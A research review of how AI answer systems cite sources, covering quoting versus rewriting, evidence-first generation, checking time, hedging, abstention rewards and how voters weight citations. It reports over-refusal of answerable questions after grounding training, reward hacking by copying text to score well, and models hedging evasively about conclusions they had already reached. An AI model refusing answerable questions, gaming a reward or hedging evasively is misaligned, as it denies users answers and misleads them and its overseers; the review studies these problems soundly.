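The four engines differed in their models, search results and style, so the audit can't isolate the effect of copying. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, kept the evidence fixed and varied the writing. For each question, GPT-4, now an outdated model, wrote an answer almost entirely from word-for-word quotes. It then rewrote that answer three times, with different instructions about what it could change. The raw source excerpts served as a fifth, fully extractive version.

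Worledge and colleagues added two more systems for comparison. In one, GPT-4 answered from memory and a Google tool searched for citations afterwards. The other was Google's Gemini app from August and September 2024, with its feature for double-checking responses. Annotators evaluated all seven systems on 480 questions.

| Version | What the writer may do | Average words | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
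| Source excerpts | Nothing, since the reader gets the excerpts themselves | 236 | Not applicable |
| Quoted | Join exact quotes with a few linking words | 57 | 90% |
| Paraphrased | Reword the quotes without adding or dropping information | 60 | 89% |
| Condensed | Drop details and draw conclusions that the quotes support | 33 | 85% |
| Abstractive | Also add information that has no source | 38 | 76% |
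| GPT-4 from memory | Write freely, with citations added afterwards | 34 | 43% |
| Google Gemini | Unknown, since Google doesn't publish how it works | 48 | 17% |

The recall figures come from the study's counts of unsupported sentences. For sentences that need a source, Worledge and colleagues give slightly different figures of 43.4% for GPT-4 answering from memory and 15.0% for Gemini. They call the condensed version "entailed" because its sources are meant to entail every sentence. GPT-4 sometimes wrote sentences that the sources didn't support, so recall was 85%.

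Fluency and perceived utility generally rose as the writing moved further from direct quotation, while citation recall fell. Most of the gain in perceived utility came before the writer started adding unsupported information. Paraphrasing the quotes raised it a little, and condensing them raised it more.

For example, one of the study's questions is whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, come from the same country. The quoted answer gives four facts about the films and their directors but doesn't include a yes or no. The paraphrased answer puts the same facts into smoother sentences but doesn't include one either. The condensed answer opens with "No" and explains in one sentence that one director was Argentine and the other is British. None of the sources states that conclusion, but it follows from them, so they fully support the sentence.

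The size of the gain is less clear. Worledge and colleagues report that perceived utility was more than 200% higher for GPT-4's answers from memory than for the source excerpts. But annotators rated utility on a scale from 1 to 3, where the largest possible increase is 200%. The percentage must therefore come from rescaled ratings, and it probably makes the difference sound larger than it was.

Although the study's quoted answers were stilted, only 144 of 554 sampled ratings (26%) fell short of the top score for usefulness. When a quoted answer did fall short, its paraphrased version got the top score 65.4% of the time and its condensed version 89.6% of the time. These rates slightly overstate the benefit of rewriting, because some of the low scores were due to chance and a second rating would have corrected them anyway. When a quoted answer fell short on fluency, the corresponding rates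 were 91.4% and 98.5%.

The most telling comparison is with Gemini, whose answers were about as fluent and useful as the condensed ones even though its citations supported far fewer sentences. Most of its unsupported sentences had no citation at all.

### What the ratings leave out

The definition of usefulness favoured short answers. An answer had to be concise as well as satisfying to get the top score, and one with too many irrelevant details got the lowest. A 236-word list of excerpts was bound to score badly, though someone researching a topic in depth might prefer it.

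Annotators also couldn't account for omissions they didn't know about. For a question about how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the quoted answer explained how to use a test strip and a handheld meter. The condensed answer mentioned the meter and the finger prick but left out the strip. Most readers would call that an improvement, but the answer would lose points under a rubric that listed every step.

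The ratings also didn't take truth into account, a common limitation. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers judge cited answers on seven qualities, such as how easy they were to follow and how many aspects of the topic they covered. The researchers left out factual correctness because judging it would have meant comparing each answer with its sources in depth.

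Finally, both Liu and colleagues and Worledge and colleagues hid the citations while annotators rated usefulness. This kept the citations from influencing the ratings, but it also left out whatever readers gain from seeing a source. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) suggests that readers value sources. Participants found answers with one citation more trustworthy than answers with none, but five citations added no more trust than one. They found answers with random citations less trustworthy than answers with valid ones. In real use, readers may therefore think better of a system that shows a valid source than these usefulness ratings imply, though trust isn't the same as usefulness.

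### Choosing the evidence before writing

In the study by Worledge and colleagues, citation precision stayed between 95% and 100% in all five versions built on the selected source material, however freely GPT-4 reworded it. This is probably because the system chose its evidence first and wrote from it, so it already had a relevant source for each sentence.

When Worledge and colleagues reviewed samples of citations by hand, they confirmed errors in 3 of 1,383 for the quoted answers and 23 of 998 for the condensed ones. The error rate was much higher for the two comparison systems, GPT-4 answering from memory (34 of 193) and Gemini (28 of 244). GPT-4 wrote its answers before any search for sources, and Google has said that Gemini's citations don't necessarily come from the pages used to produce the answer.

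Most of the errors in these two systems involved a source that shared keywords with the sentence but didn't support it. For instance, GPT-4 wrote that people use plain English to make information accessible, and one of the sources it cited was a style guide for documents from the International Organization for Standardization. The guide covers being easy to understand, but it isn't about plain English.

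Finding support after writing is especially hard for sentences that need several sources together, like the one about the benefits of cycling. A tool that checks one page at a time will reject each page, and Gemini gave at most one citation per sentence, so it couldn't have cited two pages together.

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, turned this order of work into a general method with three steps:

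1. The model picks out the relevant passages in the sources, often only part of a sentence long.
2. It sorts them into groups, one for each sentence of the answer, and puts the groups in order.
3. It writes one sentence from each group, and the passages in the group become that sentence's citations.

They used a 2023 Gemini model to test a version that merged the last two steps. They compared it with the ordinary method from the ALCE benchmark, in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. Annotators rated fluency and helpfulness out of 5 and timed their checks of the citations.

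| Task and method | Fluency | Helpfulness | Sentences with full support | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ordinary method | 4.9 | 4.7 | 87.6% | 59 |
| Questions, evidence first | 4.9 | 4.5 | 94.4% | 35 |
| Summaries, ordinary method | 4.7 | Not rated | 89.3% | 47 |
| Summaries, evidence first | 4.9 | Not rated | 79.9% | 22 |

On questions, choosing the evidence first improved support by 6.8 percentage points and left fluency unchanged. Helpfulness fell by 0.2 points, a small drop that could be real.

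On summaries, citation support was lower with the evidence-first method than with the ordinary method. The comparison favors the ordinary method because it cited whole documents, which are more likely to contain the necessary support somewhere. About 42% of the evidence-first method's unsupported sentences had partial support. The missing detail was often in the same source sentence as the selected text or in the one next to it, because the model had been given the surrounding text and used slightly more of it than it had selected.

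Writing each sentence from its own set of evidence could easily produce choppy text. Slobodkin and colleagues avoided this by showing the model the sentences it had already written. In a separate test without that context, about 30% of the 113 sentences they examined fit the rest of the text less well, mainly because the model used pronouns and other references to earlier sentences less effectively.

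The main drawback of this approach may be computing time. Slobodkin and colleagues' method calls the model several times and is slower than writing an answer in one go. Worledge and colleagues generated each quoted answer ten times and kept the one with the fewest unquoted words. They say their set-up is too slow and expensive for a commercial product.

### The time it takes to check

An answer whose citations take too long to check is less useful, even if every citation is correct. Worledge and colleagues timed annotators as they decided whether a sentence's citations fully supported it. To allow for slow and fast readers, they divided each annotator's times by that annotator's average time for quoted sentences.

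Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer to check than quoted ones, even though they contained the same information. Readers only have to make sure that an exact quote isn't out of context, but with a paraphrase they also have to compare its meaning with the source's. Sentences that GPT-4 wrote from memory took up to three times as long to check as quoted ones.

Bad citations don't explain the whole delay, because checking times also rose among fully supported sentences. The number of citations doesn't explain it either. Sentences GPT-4 wrote from memory averaged 3.14 citations, compared with 1.19 for quoted sentences, but Gemini's sentences had only one citation and still took longer to check than the condensed sentences.

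Condensed answers were 42% shorter than quoted ones, which saved reading time, but checking a whole answer took about as long or longer. Unsupported sentences were also harder to spot in condensed answers. In quoted answers, 68% of unsupported sentences had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. In condensed answers, 67% of them had citations that covered part of the claim, which a reader can discover only by reading the sources.

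Pointing to the exact passage makes up for some of this. In the study by Slobodkin and colleagues, checking time fell by 41% for answers to questions and by 53% for summaries. In *LAQuer*, Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) let the reader highlight any part of a sentence to see the evidence for just that part. This considerably shortened the text to read, but they simulated the readers' choices with a language model, so we don't know how much time it would save a person.

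The two recent studies with real users disagree about whether people use such features. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested citations that readers could expand in steps, first to an excerpt and then to the sources that the excerpt cites. Participants who used them made substantially better corrections to AI-written claims than people who asked a chatbot about the papers, for about the same effort.

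In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers used a tool that set an answer's claims beside the claims and evidence in the original papers. They trusted the AI's answers less with this tool than with ordinary citations, but edited the AI's text in much the same way. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface hindered them. The difference between the two studies may be due to how much work each tool demanded, since *Attribution Gradients* was designed to make every step take little effort.

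### Newer models

Models from 2025 cite much better than the search engines of 2023. In *Improving Attributed Long-form Question Answering with Intent Awareness*, Zhao, Naik and colleagues (2026) gave three of these models a fixed set of sources for each of 100 scientific questions. With ordinary instructions, the models' citation precision was 89% to 93% and their citation recall was 63% to 82%. These scores came from an AI judge and different questions, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 2023 figures, but the gap is large.

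Zhao and colleagues then had the models plan more explicitly. Before each paragraph, a model noted its purpose, such as defining a term or comparing two methods. It also noted beside each citation why it was citing that source. Citation recall rose by 3.5 to 6.4 points, and the share of paragraphs that addressed the question rose slightly. Completeness, measured with a rubric, barely changed.

A second benchmark, DeepScholar Bench, tests AI systems on writing the section of a research paper that describes earlier work. It scores how well the text is organised, which is the closest these tests come to measuring fluency. Results on this benchmark were mixed.

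| Model | Organisation | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 61.1 → 64.1 | 39.1 → 27.2 | 40.2 → 34.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.1 → 58.0 | 53.0 → 61.1 | 54.2 → 63.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 64.1 → 65.3 | 56.6 → 60.1 | 57.6 → 61.1 |

With the planning notes, o3 organised its text better but cited worse, Gemini cited better but organised its text less well, and Claude improved at both. All three followed the same instructions, so the apparent trade-off in the first two rows depended on the model. With only 63 writing tasks, some of these differences may be noise.

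Zhao and colleagues also showed readers the planning notes, which made long answers easier to read by guiding people's attention, especially on unfamiliar subjects. So information about why a source appears can help with reading as well as checking, but this part of the study didn't test whether more accurate citations make the text itself easier to follow.

### How much rewording a question needs

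The best balance depends on the question. Worledge and colleagues used four sets of questions and looked at what was wrong with the quoted answers that annotators found less useful, allowing for more than one fault per answer.

| Type of question | Main faults in less useful quoted answers | Did paraphrasing alone help? |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches | Too long (37.5%), sources lacked the answer (27.5%), quotes missed the answer (25.0%) | Yes |
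| The same kind of searches, to be explained to a third-grader | Wrong style (71.8%), too long (43.6%) | Yes |
| Questions that combine several facts | Too long (62.5%), facts without a conclusion (52.5%) | No |
| Medical advice | Too long (80%) | No |

Paraphrasing helps when the problem is the wording. Few web pages are written for eight-year-olds, so a quoted explanation of how the Episcopal Church is run contains words such as "bicameral" and "synodical". A paraphrase can replace these with simpler ones. It can't shorten a medical answer or draw a conclusion about two film directors, because by definition it keeps all the information and adds nothing. Answers to those questions improved only once GPT-4 could condense the quoted text.

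Sometimes a quote fails because it depends on the surrounding text. When asked who plays Jack's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*, the system quoted a sentence that referred to the actress, Elaine Stritch, only as "she." The abstractive version named her. The quote came from Stritch's own Wikipedia page, so the model didn't need to add her name from memory. If the system had selected slightly more of the page, a condensed answer could have named her with full support.

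Worledge and colleagues base their advice on the stakes and how much the information needs reworking. A lawyer looking for relevant case law, or a doctor reading a patient's history, mostly needs the original text, so the researchers recommend excerpts or quotes, which are quick to verify. Someone who wants gift ideas or a slogan has little to lose from an error and wants something new, so a freely written answer is best.

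The hardest cases, such as explaining a medical record to a patient, combine high stakes with heavy rewriting. Excerpts and quotes keep the jargon that the patient can't understand. Worledge and colleagues suggest paraphrased or condensed answers here, but warn that an expert still has to check them. None of their versions was both easy enough to verify and useful enough for these cases.

A general-purpose system could therefore choose a style for each question, or let the reader choose. It could also mix styles within an answer, quoting the most important words and paraphrasing the rest, as journalists do. In an answer about a medicine, for example, it could quote the maximum dose and explain everything else in plain language.

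## Does demanding citations make answers more hedged or more likely to decline?

Requiring citations doesn't reliably make models decline to answer more often. The largest increases come from training that also rewards declining, or that blocks easier ways to raise the score for how well sources support an answer. Models trained this way often decline questions that their sources could answer. We know less about hedging, which means qualifying a claim or attributing it to a source instead of asserting it. Citation scores can reward hedging, but no study seems to compare how much the same model hedges with and without a citation requirement.

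### Five responses to thin evidence

Suppose someone asks an AI system about natural remedies for poor sleep. The system has written three sentences, each with one citation that fully supports it. It could add that tart cherry juice helps people sleep longer, but the only relevant page it found describes a single trial, in which 20 adults slept longer after drinking the juice. The rubric has four equally weighted criteria. The first three sentences meet three of them, and the fourth requires the answer to say that the juice lengthens sleep.

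The system has five options, which the table scores by the ALCE rules for citations.

| Response | What the system adds | Citation recall | Citation precision | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assert without a citation | "Tart cherry juice helps people sleep longer." | 3/4 | 3/3 | 4/4 |
| Attach a weak citation | The same sentence, citing the trial | 3/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| Qualify | "In one trial, 20 adults slept longer after drinking tart cherry juice," citing the trial | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 or 3/4 |
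| Omit | Nothing | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| Decline this part | "The sources don't settle whether tart cherry juice helps." | 3/4 or 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/4 |

Under these rules, citing the trial for the flat claim scores worse than citing nothing. The citation lowers precision without raising recall, because one trial doesn't establish the general claim, and citation F1 falls from 0.86 to 0.75. *CiteEval* objects to this, since a partly supporting source still helps a reader check the claim when no better one exists. With TREC's half marks, citing the trial scores better than citing nothing, because recall and precision both become 3.5/4 and F1 rises from 0.86 to 0.875.

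Qualifying the claim and omitting it both get perfect citation scores, so a citation score alone gives the system no reason to mention the trial. A completeness score does, if the judge accepts the qualified sentence as meeting the fourth criterion. Qualifying then gets full marks on everything, which is the main reason to expect a combined reward to encourage hedging. If the judge requires a plain statement, the qualified sentence scores no better than leaving the claim out.

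A sentence that declines to answer has no source to cite, because no web page records what a system failed to find. ALCE gives it a citation recall of 0, like any other uncited sentence. Deng and colleagues score only sentences worth verifying, and *CiteEval* explicitly exempts sentences such as "I cannot find an answer from your documents". Human annotators for CiteEval's benchmark traced 13% of statements to something other than the retrieved sources. These include refusals, sentences that repeat the question, and sentences inferred from earlier ones.

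If refusals are exempt from citation scoring and an evaluation averages only the remaining answers, a system can raise its average by declining whole questions whose answers are hard to cite. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by scoring refusals separately. Its refusal score falls when a model declines a question that its documents can answer or answers one that they can't.

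### When a qualifier informs and when it evades

A qualified sentence is easier to support because it claims less. A page about one trial can establish what happened in that trial, but not what happens to people in general. Human raters may have to give a sentence limited to that trial full marks for support even if it barely helps the reader. In their guidelines, Rashkin and colleagues tell raters to ignore how relevant a response is to the question when rating its support.

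If a single trial is the best evidence for a claim, a qualified sentence is better because it shows the reader how little evidence there is. But "one study reports that smoking causes lung cancer" would be just as easy to support, and it would mislead anyone who didn't already know about the thousands of other studies. A system can write such a sentence about a well-studied subject because it found only one page and missed the rest of the evidence. It can also be evasive by hedging about a conclusion it has already reached.

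Zyskind (2026) measured this kind of evasion in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*. He took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers that appeared after the models were trained, and excluded those papers from the models' searches. Six leading AI systems were asked whether anyone had studied each question. In a separate session with the same retrieved papers, they had to answer yes or no. When limited to yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The gap ranged from 30 to 90 percentage points across the six systems.

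Most of the other answers called a question partly studied, or called it open but said related papers had done most of the research. On a second set of open questions, Zyskind replaced the most closely related paper with one that shared only the topic. The share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%, but the systems' yes-or-no judgments barely changed (97% "unstudied" before the swap and 91% after). A source that nearly answered a question seems to have led the systems to hedge even when they judged the question unstudied.

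Across 22 models given identical papers, the more capable ones judged the questions better but had larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.81 between capability and gap size. Asking the models to state their judgment first raised the share of plain answers only from 52% to 63%, because their descriptions of earlier work then muddied that judgment. Building the answer from the model's separate judgment and its checks of the cited papers raised the share to 92%. The hedging is therefore fixable, but Zyskind didn't vary whether the systems had to cite, so the experiment doesn't show whether citing caused it.

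Commercial products also differ widely in how confident they sound. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues put 168 debate questions to AI search engines and deep research agents in August 2025. An AI judge rated each answer's confidence from 1 to 5, and its ratings correlated at 0.72 with human annotators' ratings. The researchers called an answer overconfident if it presented only one side and scored 5. Depending on the product, 19.4% to 81.6% of the search engines' answers were overconfident, compared with 0% to 19.6% of the deep research agents' answers.

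Narayanan Venkit and colleagues count well-calibrated hedging as a strength of deep research agents, but their figures suggest that the choice of model matters too. OpenAI's search gave overconfident answers 70.7% of the time with GPT-4.5 and 16.4% with GPT-5. The rate for GPT-5 was only slightly lower in deep research mode, at 15.2%, and You.com's rate was almost the same in both modes. Cautious answers could still be poorly supported. Perplexity's deep research agent was overconfident only 5.6% of the time, yet its listed sources failed to support 97.5% of its relevant statements.

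### Rewarding citations and abstention together

Researchers have measured abstention, or declining to answer all or part of a question, much more directly than hedging. Ordinary training discourages abstention because if a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess can never score worse than "I don't know". In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared a search agent trained this way with the model it started from. Training raised accuracy from 41.25% to 51.25% but cut the rate of "I don't know" from 18.75% to 3.65%. When they gave 0.5 for "I don't know" whenever none of a group's answers was correct, the model began declining by default instead of attempting hard questions.

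Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, set a different reward for declining each question, and rewarded citations in the same training. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Declining earns

*abstention reward = 1 − p^γ − penalty*

where *p* is the model's estimated chance of getting that question right, never set below 0.05, and γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. Leaving the penalty aside, when γ is 1, declining pays better than answering if the chance of success is below 50%. When γ is 0.2, the threshold drops to about 25%. The penalty grows when the model declines more often than the estimates predict, and becomes a bonus when it declines less often.

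An AI judge also scores the documents that the model cites. Citation coverage is the share of the facts needed to reach the correct answer that appear in those documents. This differs from citation recall, since it doesn't check each sentence. Citation redundancy is a penalty of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for repetitive or irrelevant citations, which stops the model from simply citing everything. Training combines the scores in a ratio of 2:3:1:

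*advantage = 2 × outcome + 3 × citation coverage − 1 × citation redundancy*

Zhang and colleagues standardise each type of score within a group of 16 answers to the same question, so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then add the scores together.

These weights can penalise a refusal that cites nothing. Suppose half of a group's answers are wrong but cite all the necessary evidence, and the other half decline and cite nothing. Standardising turns each outcome and coverage score into +1 or −1. The wrong answers get 2 × (−1) + 3 × 1 = +1, and the refusals get 2 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −1, so training reinforces the wrong answers. If the refusals cite the same evidence as the wrong answers, the coverage scores are equal, so the refusals get +2 and the wrong answers get −2.

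The citation reward therefore favours refusals that show what the search found. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to work out which city the question means and give the length of its highways in miles. It replies "not enough information", but cites one document that identifies the city as Nanjing and another that gives the density of the city's highways but not their total length.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and tested it on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets that require combining several facts. The table gives average percentages for a version first trained on 5,000 worked examples from a stronger model.

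| Reward for declining | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 | 55.9 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 27.3 | 64.9 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 13.3 | 74.7 |
| Set per question, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 15.9 | 73.8 |
| Set per question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 | 66.2 |

Compared with no reward for declining, the per-question reward with γ at 0.2 avoided almost seven wrong answers for every correct answer lost, while the fixed reward of 0.2 avoided about 2.5.

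The averages combine results that varied by question set. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model declined 34.1% of questions and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 50.8%. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, it declined only 13.7% and accuracy stayed at about 39%. If the model had learned to recognise what it couldn't answer, we would expect it to decline more often on the harder set.

Without the worked examples, a fixed reward of 0.05 for declining made the model decline 99.9% of questions and get none right. This is probably because, when every attempt at a question fails, a refusal earns the highest reward in its group, and standardising the rewards makes that small lead count as much as a large one. The per-question reward prevented this. With γ at 0.2, the model declined 24.6% of questions and answered 45.9% correctly, compared with 1.7% and 49.3% without a reward for declining.

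Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version without the citation reward, so we can't tell whether the reward made the model decline more or less often. The changes in the table come from the reward for declining.

### Over-refusal after training for grounding

Song and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of citation training from that of training to refuse. In 2024, they trained several small models, all now outdated, on about 19,000 pairs of answers. The preferred answer was correct and well cited if the documents supported at least one of the expected claims, and was a refusal if they didn't. They compared the results with FRONT, an earlier method that trains models to cite well but not to refuse. For the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the percentages were:

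| Question set | Questions the documents could answer | Answered after FRONT | Answered after Song and colleagues' training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64.3 | 99.1 | 56.4 |
| QAMPARI | 29.5 | 100 | 22.4 |
| ELI5 | 20.7 | 99.5 | 15.5 |

After FRONT's citation training, the model still answered almost every question. On all three datasets, the model trained by Song and colleagues answered fewer questions than the documents could support, and on ASQA it must have declined at least 12% of the answerable ones. The same model answered every ASQA question when they left unanswerable questions out of the training data, so the examples of refusal had caused it to decline. Those examples also raised citation F1 from 81.4 to 88.3, though some of that gain may come from skipping questions that were hard to cite.

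After the same training, a smaller Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters made both kinds of mistake. It declined 11% of the answerable ASQA questions, compared with 1.3% after FRONT, and answered about 58% of the unanswerable ones. Declining less often would have reduced the first kind of mistake but increased the second.

Larger models that hadn't had this training also misjudged when to refuse. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 models, since replaced by newer ones, on questions and sources they had altered, for instance by adding a contradiction or removing a key fact. The best scores for refusing for the right reason were 73.0% with one document and 47.4% with several. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made with one document, but it wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. Zhou, Huang and colleagues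 (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, also found pronounced over-refusal, and reducing it didn't necessarily make models more accurate or better calibrated.

Declining to answer when the sources are insufficient can still deprive the reader of a correct answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that when the documents didn't contain enough information to answer a question, models gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, but were still right in many cases. Song and colleagues' rule would count those correct answers as failures because the documents didn't support them. That rule makes sense for a tool that must report only what is in a set of files, but less so for a general assistant.

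A later method from some of the same researchers had very different effects on different models. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) gave models separate rewards for correct statements, correct citations and declining only unanswerable questions. A Llama 3.1 model went from answering 1% to 4% of questions before training to answering all of them afterwards. Models that reasoned before answering ended up answering between 50% and 80%, and generally became better at telling which questions to decline.

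The reward for declining also favored stock wording, because it counted a refusal only if the text closely matched a standard apology. A model that explained exactly what was missing could get no reward. *HopRefusalBench* (2026), a test for search agents, instead credits refusals that identify why the question can't be answered and counts generic ones as a fault.

Training can increase refusals even without rewarding them. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for the share of their sentences that the retrieved passages supported, without asking for citations. On ASQA, Qwen3.5-9B declined 6.1% of questions before training and none afterwards, because writing very short answers made mostly of copied text was an easier way to score well. Adding a penalty for drifting too far from the original model raised refusals to 14.7%, and penalising copying instead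 raised them to 64.5%. Refusing is safe under this reward because a refusal makes no unsupported claims.

The same rewards hardly changed how often Llama models declined to answer. Across five sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B declined 4.7% of the time before training, 4.0% after training with the penalty for drifting, and 7.0% after training with the penalty for copying.

Pham and colleagues then gave credit only for supported sentences that the model had written itself and that contained information beyond what was in the question. Over the same five sets, Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate fell from 4.9% to 0.2%. But the model also stopped declining some questions that the passages didn't answer, and an AI judge preferred the original model's refusals on those questions.

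## What do people and AI judges reward when they compare cited answers?

Ordinary users comparing two AI answers tend to prefer the one with more citations, and irrelevant citations seem to help almost as much as supporting ones. Researchers comparing scientific answers reward citations that support the text and penalize citations that don't. AI judges respond to citations too, but if they can't open the sources, they can judge only how the citations look. The evidence about people comes from correlations in their votes, so it doesn't prove that citations caused an answer to win.

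These preferences matter because developers train models on them. A vote records which answer won, but not why. A reward model that learns to predict votes also learns how much citations influenced the voters, so training gives citations a weight that nobody set deliberately.

### Estimating the hidden weight

Researchers can estimate that weight with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that turns the results of paired contests into ratings. Each AI system gets a strength, and the larger the gap between two systems, the more likely the stronger one is to win. To measure the effect of citations, researchers add a term for the difference between the two answers:

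*probability that A wins = σ(strength of A's system − strength of B's system + γ × (citations in A − citations in B))*

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. A computer finds the system strengths and the γ that make the recorded votes most likely. A positive γ means that answers with more citations won more often than their systems' strengths would predict. For example, if two systems are equally strong and γ is 0.2, an answer that is one unit ahead on citations has a σ(0.2), or 55%, chance of winning, compared with σ(0), or 50%, if the answers are level on citations. Length and other features can each have their own term and γ.

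Reward models that score each answer usually learn from preferences in the same way as the regression. *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives the probability that A wins as σ(score of A − score of B). The regression is therefore a simple reward model whose weights a person can read. A real reward model takes in the whole text and can learn from features that nobody thought to measure.

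### Ordinary users

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on a public website between March and May 2025. Visitors asked their own questions, received answers from two unnamed AI search systems, and picked the one they preferred. They tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. Between evenly matched systems, a lead of one unit on the study's normalised scale would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 55% for number of citations (coefficient 0.209) and to 58% for length (coefficient 0.334).

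Arena, which hosts the site, analyzed about 7,000 of these votes earlier and found that length and citation count each had a clear effect, even after accounting for the other and for the type of source. This suggests that voters didn't favor answers with more citations only because those answers tend to be longer.

The number of citations mattered most for questions that asked for analysis, such as the pros and cons of nuclear energy, and had no clear effect when users wanted practical guidance, such as how to install a piece of software. The type of source mattered less than the number. Voters slightly favoured answers that cited technical sites, blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and found that the cited Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or out of date when the question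 was about the news.

To test whether citation quality mattered, the researchers fetched the cited pages for about 800 conversations. A language model labelled each cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, and contradicting citations had no clear effect.

This doesn't show that people like irrelevant citations, because an answer that makes more claims has more room for them, and their number may partly reflect how much the answer covers. But if voters had been checking, irrelevant citations should have done much worse than supporting ones. Many of the irrelevant citations were also near misses, such as a page on a related subject or a source that didn't quite support the whole claim, and a voter would have had to open the page to notice.

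These votes are noisy personal judgments. When three experts reviewed 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The preferences still affect which systems look best. After Miroyan and colleagues adjusted for length, citation count and type of source, the scores of the leading systems moved closer together, especially among systems from the same company.

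### Researchers

In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar contest for questions about scientific literature. Their analysis covers 20,832 votes. The initial voters were 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. Both systems answering a question received the same 30 excerpts from papers, so neither could win by searching better. The team also removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points. The table compares the two platforms' coefficients.

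| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, counted together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | No clear effect | Counted with irrelevant ones |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

If one of two evenly matched answers gains one unit of supporting citations and one unit of irrelevant ones, the effects cancel out under SciArena's coefficients, and that answer's chance of winning stays at 50%. Search Arena's coefficients add up to 0.56, which raises the chance to 64%. Search Arena votes would therefore give a reward model little training signal for distinguishing supporting citations from irrelevant ones, while SciArena votes would provide that signal.

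The researchers' votes were also more consistent. A second expert in a similar field agreed with the first 82% of the time, and experts who judged the same pair again at least two weeks later made the same choice 94% of the time.

SciArena's result also has weaknesses. An AI model, o4-mini, labelled whether citations gave support in a sample of 3,000 votes. Because the analysis combined irrelevant and contradicting citations, it can't show whether researchers would penalise a citation that was merely irrelevant. Answers with good citations may also have other strengths. When Zhao and colleagues read 200 comparisons involving o3, the top-ranked model, they found that it explained the cited papers in more detail, used more precise terms, organised its answers better and covered topics more fully.

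### More sources, fewer repeats

In August 2026, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, separated two things that a simple count mixes together, namely how many citations an answer has and how widely it spreads them across sources. They measured the spread, which they call citation diversity, with a formula from information theory:

*diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ*

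Here *pᵢ* is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. The four answers below show that diversity and count can vary independently.

| How the answer cites | Citation count | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Four sources, once each | 4 | 2.00 |
| Four sources, twice each | 8 | 2.00 |
| One source five times and three others once each | 8 | 1.55 |
| Eight sources, once each | 8 | 3.00 |

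The first two answers have the same diversity, so the second answer's extra citations are all repeats. So when an analysis holds diversity fixed, the effect of citation count is mostly the effect of citing the same sources again.

Hou and colleagues applied this to 12,249 comparisons from SciArena and 169 from ResearchQA, a set of research questions drawn from survey articles. They kept only comparisons in which the voter had a clear preference and both answers contained citations. The ResearchQA votes came from 31 annotators with PhD-level training, who always compared the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

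Their method is a mixed-effects model that extends the Bradley-Terry model. It estimates an overall effect for each feature but lets that effect vary between groups, which for SciArena were subjects, question types and pairs of systems. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one subject or system will be mistaken for a general preference. The analysis also accounted for answer length and for how much of each answer's content was missing from the other.

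Each effect is the change in an answer's chance of winning when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation, which is a typical difference between two answers. In SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised the chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, and an increase of one standard deviation in citation count lowered it by 3.5 points. In ResearchQA, diversity raised it by 11.7 points and citation count lowered it by 6.5.

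ResearchQA answers ended with a numbered reference list, and sometimes a number in the text had no entry in the list, or an entry in the list was never cited in the text. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points.

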